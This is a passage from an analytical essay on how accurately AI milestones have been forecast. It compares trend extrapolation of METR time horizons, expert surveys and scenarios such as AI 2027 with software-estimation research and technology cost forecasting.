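All of these formulas require the forecaster to define the milestone. A working month is a convenient task length for an example, but a forecaster interested in AI systems that can replace researchers might prefer a working year of 2,000 hours. That adds 3.6 doublings, or 14 to 25 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two more doublings, or another 8 to 14 months, if the curve has the shape in the earlier example.

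Cotra suggests very long horizons may not be necessary. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a team can break a month-long project into pieces that different people work on. If AI agents could divide large projects in the same way, a system with an 80-hour horizon might make steady progress on a project of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. The required horizon could still be anywhere from about two working weeks to several years, and a forecaster can't tell which from the trend.

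The forecaster also has to judge how well test results carry over to real jobs. METR's tasks are clearly specified and need little background, and METR compares an AI system's performance on them to that of a new hire or freelancer, not an experienced employee. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that a computer can't score. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. In its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on AI companies' internal work are also far shorter than those on tests.

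A constant gap between tests and jobs would only delay the forecast by a fixed number of doublings. If job horizons were one-tenth as long as test horizons, they would reach each level 13 to 23 months later. If the gap is growing, job horizons double more slowly than test horizons, and the delay grows too. COCOMO's users could record their own results to find out how their company differed from the projects behind the formula. Forecasters outside the AI companies have few such records.

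### Surveys and panels

Surveys of AI researchers rely entirely on judgment. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the largest series, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Some estimated the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within a given number of years, while others estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

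Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Some change was reasonable because new AI systems had come out in between, but a shift of decades within a year suggests that many respondents didn't have firm views about such distant events. Respondents know a lot about AI research, but few have practiced forecasting, and nobody can yet score their long-range answers.

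Researchers who run forecasting panels try to solve this by asking questions more often and about nearer dates. The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. Every month, the institute asks more than 300 experts from universities, AI companies, economics and policy research for new forecasts. The questions cover specific results, such as test scores, as well as the use of AI and its economic effects. A group of superforecasters, who need not know much about AI, answers the same questions.

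The researcher survey is most like asking many software engineers for one early estimate of a project that none of them will build. The monthly panel is more like a company that records how accurate its estimators have been. Such records help a little in choosing software estimators. It is harder to say whether a good record on questions about next year carries over to questions about 2040, because the long-range questions won't be resolved for years.

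### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public data can support formulas like these. He had set out to build his own forecast but decided that the records could not support his planned analysis without strong extra assumptions. He collected evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

A formula that connects computing power to time horizons needs both figures for the same systems, and Costa found both for only seven. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, had no estimate of training computation, so such a formula has the least data on the newest closed systems. The other 35 systems were open-weight (anyone can download them) and all had estimates of training computation, but none had a METR time horizon.

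The evidence also comes from few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of 26 systems, so they amount to far fewer than 52 independent observations. Any flaw in METR's tasks or human completion times would affect them all.

Costa also compared the two versions of METR's measure on seven systems measured under both. Each doubling under version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings under version 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster therefore can't convert old results to the new version by multiplying them all by the same number. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only seven systems, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems.

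Costa did the audit alone and chose the systems partly for the analysis he had planned, so the percentages don't apply to all AI systems or evaluations. AI companies may also have much better private data. Costa mainly recommends that forecasters state which version of a measure a date depends on and test their method on past data.

### Which software conditions hold?

In the software studies, formulas tended to do better when an organization had fitted them to its own projects. By that standard, the time-horizon trend is well suited to predicting METR's next measurement on similar tasks. It is less suited to predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job, which is more like applying COCOMO's default settings to a company whose work differs from the projects those settings were based on.

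Formulas also need a stable relationship, but the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019. In the 1991 study that Jørgensen cites, judgment did better than formulas in unstable situations. If the same is true for AI milestones, the advantage goes to people who understand why the pace is changing and whether the cause will last.

In software estimation, experts did best when they knew something the formula left out. Some employees of AI companies have this kind of knowledge, because they have used unreleased systems and know how much computing power their company plans to buy. They may also benefit from predicting an early date. Most survey respondents lack such inside knowledge, so they resemble the experts in Jørgensen's review who received only the formula's inputs.

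Boehm's argument that a formula makes pressure on an estimate visible partly holds for AI forecasts. A forecaster who wants an early date can fit the trend to data from 2024 onward and set a low threshold for the milestone. Readers can see both choices and redo the calculation, which they can't do with an intuitive estimate.

Combining methods helped in software because formulas and people made different errors. Sarma and colleagues consider surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models independent, so they treat the shift towards earlier dates across all three as a stronger signal. That independence is doubtful, because Ho and colleagues' index and the AI Futures model both use METR's horizons, and many panelists have probably seen METR's chart. A forecaster who averages an extrapolation of METR's trend with a panel's median may be counting some of the same measurements twice.

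## Have AI milestones arrived later or sooner than forecast?

For several decades, AI milestones mostly arrived much later than forecast. Since about 2021, they have more often arrived early, sometimes by many years. Some recent milestones have still been late, including some that leaders of AI companies had forecast themselves.

If a forecaster gave only a year, we use the middle of that year to calculate the time ratio. If the forecast date has passed and the milestone still hasn't arrived, we can only give a minimum ratio, which rises until it arrives.

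### Early optimism

In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer 1956 workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. People often cite this forecast as the first case of AI optimism, but we can't calculate a time ratio for it because the proposal didn't define "a significant advance".

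In November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made the more specific prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The time ratio is about 4, the same as for Kahneman's textbook.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion operations per second to match the human brain, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. Virginia Tech built a machine of roughly that speed for about $5 million in 2003, a time ratio of about 0.7. Moravec was right about the hardware trend, but hardware alone was not enough for any computer of 2003 or 2010 to do what a person can.

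Driverless cars have a similar history of missed dates. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about eight years after Brin's forecast. The ratio of actual to forecast time was therefore 1.6. A stricter milestone, such as driverless rides in most American cities, would give a higher ratio.

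In 2016, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts the forecast as missed because AI hasn't displaced radiologists. Displacement is a harder test than Hinton's claim, since software could read scans better than a radiologist without taking over the rest of the job.

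### Underestimated progress since 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, ran the first of several contests in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on AI tests. One test was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best system scored 6.9% at the time, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and slightly over 50% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress they had expected to take nearly four years took less than one. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

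A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general.

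The tournament's best-known missed forecast was of when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points. The time ratio was about 0.4 for the experts and 0.2 for the superforecasters.

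The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed in September 2026, and the Riemann proof in November. The researchers had expected it to take almost 30 years, but it took less than two, a time ratio of 0.06.

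People who forecast for practice or for a living also expected a longer wait. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He considers that estimate "woefully off", though a single event can't show that it was wrong, since events with a 7% probability should happen about one time in 14. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

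Todd also checked his own forecasts of AI test scores. After joining the panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. He expected 97% in 2030, but systems reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but the best system scored 53% by the end of 2025. On each test, most other panelists gave lower forecasts for 2026 than Todd did, so they were even further off.

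He gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thought about scores in percentage points, although on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He did better after correcting both mistakes. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours at the end of 2026, which looked about right in October. Most forecasters had expected three hours, which AI systems reached in April.

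Forecasters also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Their median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue (current revenue projected over a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, up from about $6.4 billion a year earlier. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate through 2025, it passed $16 billion after about seven months, a time ratio of 0.6.

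The pattern continued in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they had $100 billion by July. Revenue is useful evidence of capability because customers have to find a system worth paying for, which a high test score doesn't guarantee. But the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high. He predicted annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure was $60 billion, according to *How did Leopold do*, a review of his forecasts.

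### Test scores that came late

The same 421 people overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real open-source projects. When they made their forecasts, around the start of 2025, the best score was about 72%. They expected it to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 80.9%, a little over half of the expected rise. Some forecasters had argued that AI companies train specifically for this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound, and it can't fully explain the shortfall. Flawed questions are probably not the cause, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one system.

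On the other four tests in the survey, the median forecast was nearly right twice and too low twice. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. More than half a year later, Todd forecast 32% on the same test by the end of 2026. His forecast was 8 points below the survey's, which missed the result by only 0.7 points, so FrontierMath can't have been inherently unpredictable, and accuracy also depended on who made the forecast.

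The scenario AI 2027 was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Published in April 2025, it predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year. The best score by then was 74.5%, and by the end of the year it was still 80.9%. If we count the end of August as the middle of the year, the time ratio was above 1.8. A gap of a few percentage points can mean a long delay when scores rise slowly.

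### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 described month by month how AI might progress until it exceeded human ability in almost everything. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). With more data in July, they raised this to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they were averaged.

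A time ratio is the reciprocal of a pace. If a scenario allows 12 months for some progress and actual progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, it takes 12 / 0.75, or 16 months, which is a time ratio of 1.33.

| Pace compared with AI 2027 | Time ratio |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.54 |
| 70% | 1.43 |
| 75% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 1.11 |

AI 2027's ratio of 1.33 is close to the usual software overrun of 30–40% in effort and cost, and a little higher than the ratios of 1.1 to 1.25 for ordinary software schedules. By this measure, its forecast erred in the same direction as a typical software plan and by a similar amount.

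A short delay can be large relative to the length of the forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged in late September 2025 that reality was about a month behind the scenario. A commenter pointed out that the predictions being checked were for August, only about four months after publication. Taking five months instead of four is a ratio of about 1.25, which would make a two-year forecast six months late.

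Individual measures differed widely in pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its market valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error.

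The average also depends on what is averaged. Suppose one measure moves at half the predicted pace and another at one and a half times that pace. Their average pace is 100% of the prediction, but they take 2 and 0.67 times as long as predicted, which averages to 1.33 times as long. Lifland and Kokotajlo got about 58–66% of the predicted pace when they averaged categories of predictions, but 75% when they averaged the individual predictions, which had a median of 84%.

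The slowest measure was how much AI speeds up AI companies' own research and development. One of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this speed-up directly. The measure scored low mainly because the estimate of the speed-up in April 2025, when the scenario began, was later lowered.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had this acceleration arriving about 24 months after its publication, but on this estimate it took about 19, a time ratio of 0.8. The result surprised Lifland and colleagues, whose most aggressive model in August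 had given it a chance of less than 4%. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Scenarios and medians

A scenario's dates may differ from its authors' forecasts. In a note added later to *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year tends to come before the median because delays have no upper limit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 in the scenario partly because changing it would have been annoying.

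Whether progress counts as late depends on which forecast we score it against. In AI 2027, the intelligence explosion happens during 2027. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. It would then take a third longer to arrive than in the scenario, but would be roughly on time by Kokotajlo's median of 2028. The same problem arose with Grimstad and colleagues' software estimates, some of which included buffers and some of which did not.

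The forecasters have also revised their medians several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By August, it had reached November 2027. Scoring only the latest forecast will make the forecaster look more accurate, as with the revised plan for the British benefits project.

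Revisions can also overcorrect. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, revisited arguments that AI systems might have an eight-hour time horizon by then. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than in the past. In the version of the post on the Redwood Research blog, he predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years.

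On METR's revised scale, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours that month. At Greenblatt's rate, the horizon would have reached 12 hours around June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about that level in February, which gives a time ratio of about 0.6. The measurement is too imprecise to establish that progress was early, because its confidence interval extends down to 5.3 hours, which would put progress behind Greenblatt's rate.

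### Dates that companies set themselves

In October 2025, OpenAI set a deadline for its automated research intern, and eleven months later it declared the goal met on schedule. The ratio of actual to forecast time is about 1, by the company's own measurements and definition.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort in its research organization for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. These facts fit the modest definition of an intern but would not meet the next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

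Some predictions by company leaders have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger lists three for 2025 as missed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce, and xAI founder Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human.

Only the first of these has a clear threshold. AI 2027 also predicted that coding agents would work more like employees in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this fairly accurate, partly because sales of Anthropic's coding agent had grown quickly. The two graders reached opposite verdicts on similar predictions. They had different standards, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. The Ledger had two AI models check its verdicts, but that doesn't make the predictions any less vague.

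Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic. He suggests that readers should have assumed that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18, or one to three times as long. Todd calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, which is fair in calendar time, since they were off by a year at most while many researchers were off by decades. But the middle of his range is twice the forecast time, a much larger overrun than in an ordinary software schedule.

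More of these dates are approaching, including OpenAI's 2028 goal and Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could fully, or almost fully, automate AI research. Anthropic's descriptions leave important details open, so the post has to infer some of them, as would an outsider grading the forecast.

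### Twelve forecasts compared

The table lists twelve of these forecasts in the order people made them. "At most" means the score had passed the predicted level by the date shown, but may have done so earlier.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Made | Predicted | Reached | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Simon | Nov 1957 | 1967 | May 1997 | 4 |
| Public rides in driverless cars | Brin | Sep 2012 | Sep 2017 | Oct 2020 | 1.6 |
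| Displacing radiologists | Hinton | 2016 | 2021 | Not by Aug 2026 | Above 1.9 |
| About 50% on MATH | Steinhardt's forecasters | Aug 2021 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2022 | 0.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal | Tournament experts | Mid-2022 | 2030 | Jul 2025 | 0.4 |
| Major open mathematics problem | AI researchers | Dec 2024 | 2054 | Sep 2026 | 0.06 |
| 40% on FrontierMath | 421 survey respondents | Early 2025 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | 1 |
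| 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 421 survey respondents | Early 2025 | Dec 2025 | Not by Dec 2025 | Above 1 |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Apr 2025 | Mid-2025 | Not by Dec 2025 | Above 1.8 |
| 32% on FrontierMath | Todd | Aug 2025 | Dec 2026 | By Dec 2025 | At most 0.3 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | Aug 2025 | Dec 2026 | By Dec 2025 | At most 0.3 |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Oct 2025 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2026 | About 1 |

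Five of the twelve were late, five were early and two were about on time. The spread is far wider than for software schedules. The average project's ratio in the software studies was between 1.1 and 2, whereas the largest ratio here is more than 60 times the smallest. An average of the twelve would mean little because they are forecasts that people remembered or chose to grade, not a random sample.

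### Why the early arrivals may mislead

Milestones that arrive earlier than forecast enter the record before those that arrive late. Suppose that in 2022 a panel predicts that ten milestones will all arrive in 2032, and that five arrive in 2025 and five in 2042. An analyst checking the record in 2026 would find five time ratios of 0.3 and no late arrivals. The other five ratios, each equal to 2, can't be calculated until 2042. The Olympiad and the open mathematics problem are in the table because they came early. If they had been on course to arrive late, their forecasts would still be unresolved, like the same researchers' forecasts about the automation of all jobs.

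We can avoid this bias by counting every question in a set that was all due by the same date. Of the five tests in the survey for 2025, which is such a set, two ended well above the median forecast, two ended close to it, and one ended below it. In the tournament, whose 38 questions were also due by a set time, forecasters again underestimated AI progress. So recent forecasts really have been too slow, but typically by much less than the 0.06 for the mathematics problem suggests.

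The record also leaves out some early arrivals. The Metaculus question on the Millennium problems is still open because of its strict wording, and Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon is hard to score on METR's original tasks because they became too easy. A forecast that is still open therefore does not necessarily mean that the milestone is late.

Long-range forecasts also allow more extreme ratios. Someone who expects a milestone in 30 years is off by a factor of 15 if it arrives in two, as the AI researchers were. For a 12-month forecast to be off by as much, the milestone would have to arrive within 24 days. Most software projects last months or a few years, so the fairest AI forecasts to compare them with are those for the next year or two. Todd's forecasts underestimated progress even over that period, while the SWE-bench forecasts overestimated it.

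The type of milestone also matters. Seven of the twelve concern test scores, counting the Olympiad, and it is much easier to train a system for a test than for a job. The two in the table that concern a job are Hinton's, which was late, and OpenAI's, which the company met using a narrow definition. Most forecasters, Todd included, were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. But revenue grew faster than most expected, and AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected. Some early arrivals were therefore outside tests, but this does not show that AI will take over whole jobs sooner than forecast.

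Finally, the recent forecasts aren't independent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied thousands of software projects spanning 13 years, and a delay in one usually didn't affect the others. Most of the recent AI results come from 2025 and 2026, and many have the same cause, the faster progress that began around 2024. If that progress had slowed again in early 2025, which Todd then thought possible, many of the forecasts that turned out too slow would have been too fast.

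## Does the planning fallacy apply to a forecast read off a trend?

Software projects tend to finish later than planned, but many recent forecasts have predicted AI progress that was too slow. One proposed explanation is that a project planner imagines the steps and adds up their durations, whereas many AI forecasters extend a measured rate of progress. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the planning fallacy affects only predictions made from imagined steps. If he is right, a manager who distrusts software dates shouldn't automatically add a delay to a date taken from METR's chart.

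### The 2023 dialogue

Kokotajlo made this argument in a written dialogue that Habryka, Ajeya Cotra and colleagues published as *AI Timelines* in November 2023. The main question was when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40.

Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra disagreed partly about Hofstadter's law, a joke by the writer Douglas Hofstadter that work always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law. Cotra told Kokotajlo that his timetable seemed to allow little time for such delays. Erdil said he disagreed with Cotra for the same reason. Habryka's summary credits the objection to Erdil, but Cotra raised it first.

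Kokotajlo answered that he would allow for the law by adding about three years, and guessed that Erdil and Cotra would multiply instead. Erdil said he would multiply for a forecast about anything, and that adding seemed "pretty bad" without a reason specific to the subject. Cotra didn't say which she preferred.

Kokotajlo's defense of adding has three premises. The first is that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, which arises when people imagine a series of steps. The second is that the fallacy doesn't arise when people extend a trend. He said nobody would look at the exponential progress in computer chips or solar power and then halve the slope of the line to allow for Hofstadter's law. (On a logarithmic chart, halving the slope doubles the time to every future level, so it is the same as multiplying the forecast by two.) The third is that early dates for AGI depended more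 on imagined steps, and later dates more on trends. It follows that mainly the early dates need stretching.

Kokotajlo accepted that the planning fallacy could affect his own forecast. He said he could easily picture the milestone arriving in 2025, about two years away, and had doubled the wait to get 2027. Earlier in the dialogue, he had also admitted to falling for the fallacy by assuming that at least one AI company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI. But he rejected a correction that would add something like 15 years.

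### Adding and multiplying

The table applies both corrections to a 4-year and a 20-year forecast. The factor of 1.33 is AI 2027's time ratio, which is close to a typical software overrun.

| Forecast | Add 3 years | Multiply by 1.33 | Multiply by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 years | 5.3 years | 8 years |
| 20 years | 23 years | 26.7 years | 40 years |

For a milestone forecast to be four years away, adding three years lengthens the forecast nearly as much as doubling it, and much more than a correction based on software records would. At 20 years, adding three lengthens it by only 15%, so the choice between adding and doubling matters mostly for distant milestones.

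Software research generally supports correcting a forecast by a percentage, because it reports overruns as percentages and has found no clear tendency for those percentages to shrink as projects grow. But few software projects last more than a few years, so we can't tell from the records whether a 20-year forecast needs the same percentage correction as a one-year plan.

Multiplying one part of a forecast can add the same number of years to short and long forecasts. Suppose every forecast contains three years of engineering steps, and the rest of the wait comes from a trend. A 4-year forecast then has one year of trend, and a 20-year forecast has 17. Doubling only the steps adds three years to both. If steps made up half of the 20-year forecast, doubling them would add ten years. Kokotajlo and Erdil could therefore agree that imagined steps take twice as long as expected and still disagree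 about the date, because they disagree about how much of the forecast consists of steps.

Cotra had a separate reason for doubting a 4-year median. She argued that when the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, uncertainty on almost any point favors "more", because there is little room for the date to move earlier. Another participant asked why this wouldn't apply equally to 20 years. She replied that it might, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult changes to society over 20 years than over four. Her argument applies to a forecaster who has treated the most likely date as the median, but less to one who has already allowed for possible long delays.

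### Newman's objection to AI 2027

In April 2025, Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, used similar reasoning against AI 2027. The scenario and its supporting forecasts chain together many stages, with an intuitive estimate for each, and Newman argued that this makes them prone to Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable critique to the extent that the dates came from something like planning, in which case there was probably a bias to correct. He wanted to think more about how closely the method resembled planning.

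Some of it did. For several stages, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then how much AI would speed up the work. The first estimate is the kind that software researchers have studied for decades, and dividing it by a speed-up doesn't remove its error. For example, a stage that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes the work ten times as fast. If people would really have needed 30% longer, the stage takes just over six months, which is also 30% longer, though the delay is shorter in calendar time.

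A scenario with many stages is also unlikely to happen exactly as described. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the scenario, says that specific claims are less likely to be true than vague ones, and that the team accepted this because working through the details was valuable. If a scenario has ten independent stages and each has a 90% chance of going as described, the whole scenario has a 35% chance. That low probability doesn't necessarily mean the scenario's dates are too early, because researchers might find a shortcut around a stage as well as run into an unexpected obstacle. This uncertainty is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, whereas the planning fallacy is a reason to move it later.

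The record so far suggests that AI 2027's dates should have been slightly later. Kokotajlo's median had moved past the scenario's dates by publication, and events have since progressed at roughly three-quarters of the scenario's pace. Both facts fit Newman's objection, but they provide little evidence about forecasts that extend a trend without imagining the stages.

### Whether a trend already contains past delays

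A trend includes the effects of past setbacks. METR plots AI systems by release date, so its data already include any delays from failed training runs, late chips and postponed launches. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that such problems will continue at about their past rate. This is a form of the outside view, with the technology's own history as the reference class.

Past costs can reflect problems that experts leave out of their forecasts, as nuclear power shows. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites evidence that expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. In the paper's own data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year on average. Anyone who extended that trend would have forecast higher costs, without needing to know which parts of the next reactor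 would cause trouble.

Farmer and Lafond's main contribution was to test extrapolation against past data. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and beer. For each of the 53 that had clearly improved, they started from a past date, measured the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and extended that trend by up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecasts that they could check against actual costs.

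Trend forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias towards progress that was too fast or too slow. Further ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast, although far fewer histories were long enough to test this. Over a few years, then, trend forecasts showed nothing like the usual software overrun. Any optimism appeared in the longer forecasts, which Kokotajlo considered safer from the planning fallacy.

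The test was somewhat easier for trend forecasts than real forecasting would be. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear power, because their costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at a past date couldn't have known which technologies would be removed, and some of the 13 may have had a few years of falling costs that would have tempted people to extrapolate. The result therefore shows that trend forecasts are roughly unbiased for technologies that keep improving, but it doesn't show how often technologies stop improving.

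Having no bias also doesn't make a forecast accurate. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, a technology's progress varies randomly around a constant average rate, and the typical forecast error is proportional to

√(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to measure the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate over time. The second comes from having measured the average rate imperfectly. With five years of data, the formula gives about 2.7 for a 4-year forecast and 10 for a 20-year forecast, so the typical error is 3.7 times as large for a forecast five times as long. The size of the error therefore does grow nearly in proportion to the length of the forecast, as Erdil's multiplication would suggest, but it can fall on either side.

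The second term is the larger one when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. METR's fast trend since 2024 rests on less than three years of data. If AI progress behaved like the technologies in this model, uncertainty about the rate would be the main source of error in any forecast from that trend more than about three years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster improved less steadily from year to year, so the speed of AI progress is no reason to expect it to be unusually regular.

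### Experts and trends in energy

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests judgment against trends in a setting where forecasters don't have to plan the work themselves. It checks cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various earlier years, against actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from experts, and others came from formulas that extended past costs, either over time or as production grew.

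CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* found that the formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the formulas' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, costs had fallen further by 2019 than either method's median forecast, so moving the forecast dates later would have made most of these forecasts worse.

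Meng and colleagues attribute these underestimates of progress partly to government policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. Their evidence is narrower than Farmer and Lafond's, covering only six related technologies and forecasts of at most ten years. They also warn against assuming that formulas beat experts everywhere. As with the recent AI results, the fact that every forecast underestimated progress during one boom is weak evidence that trend forecasts usually do.

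Later energy forecasts show how much experts can underestimate falling costs. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. A curve fitted to those forecasts has battery prices reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but battery packs had already reached that price in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that the wind power costs experts predicted in 2020 were half those predicted in 2015.

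Experts may also have a social reason to be cautious. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, a researcher named Gambhir says experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. AI forecasters may feel the same pressure. But experts on nuclear power were too optimistic for decades, so knowing that a forecast date came from an expert isn't enough to decide which way to correct it.

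### Misjudging exponential growth

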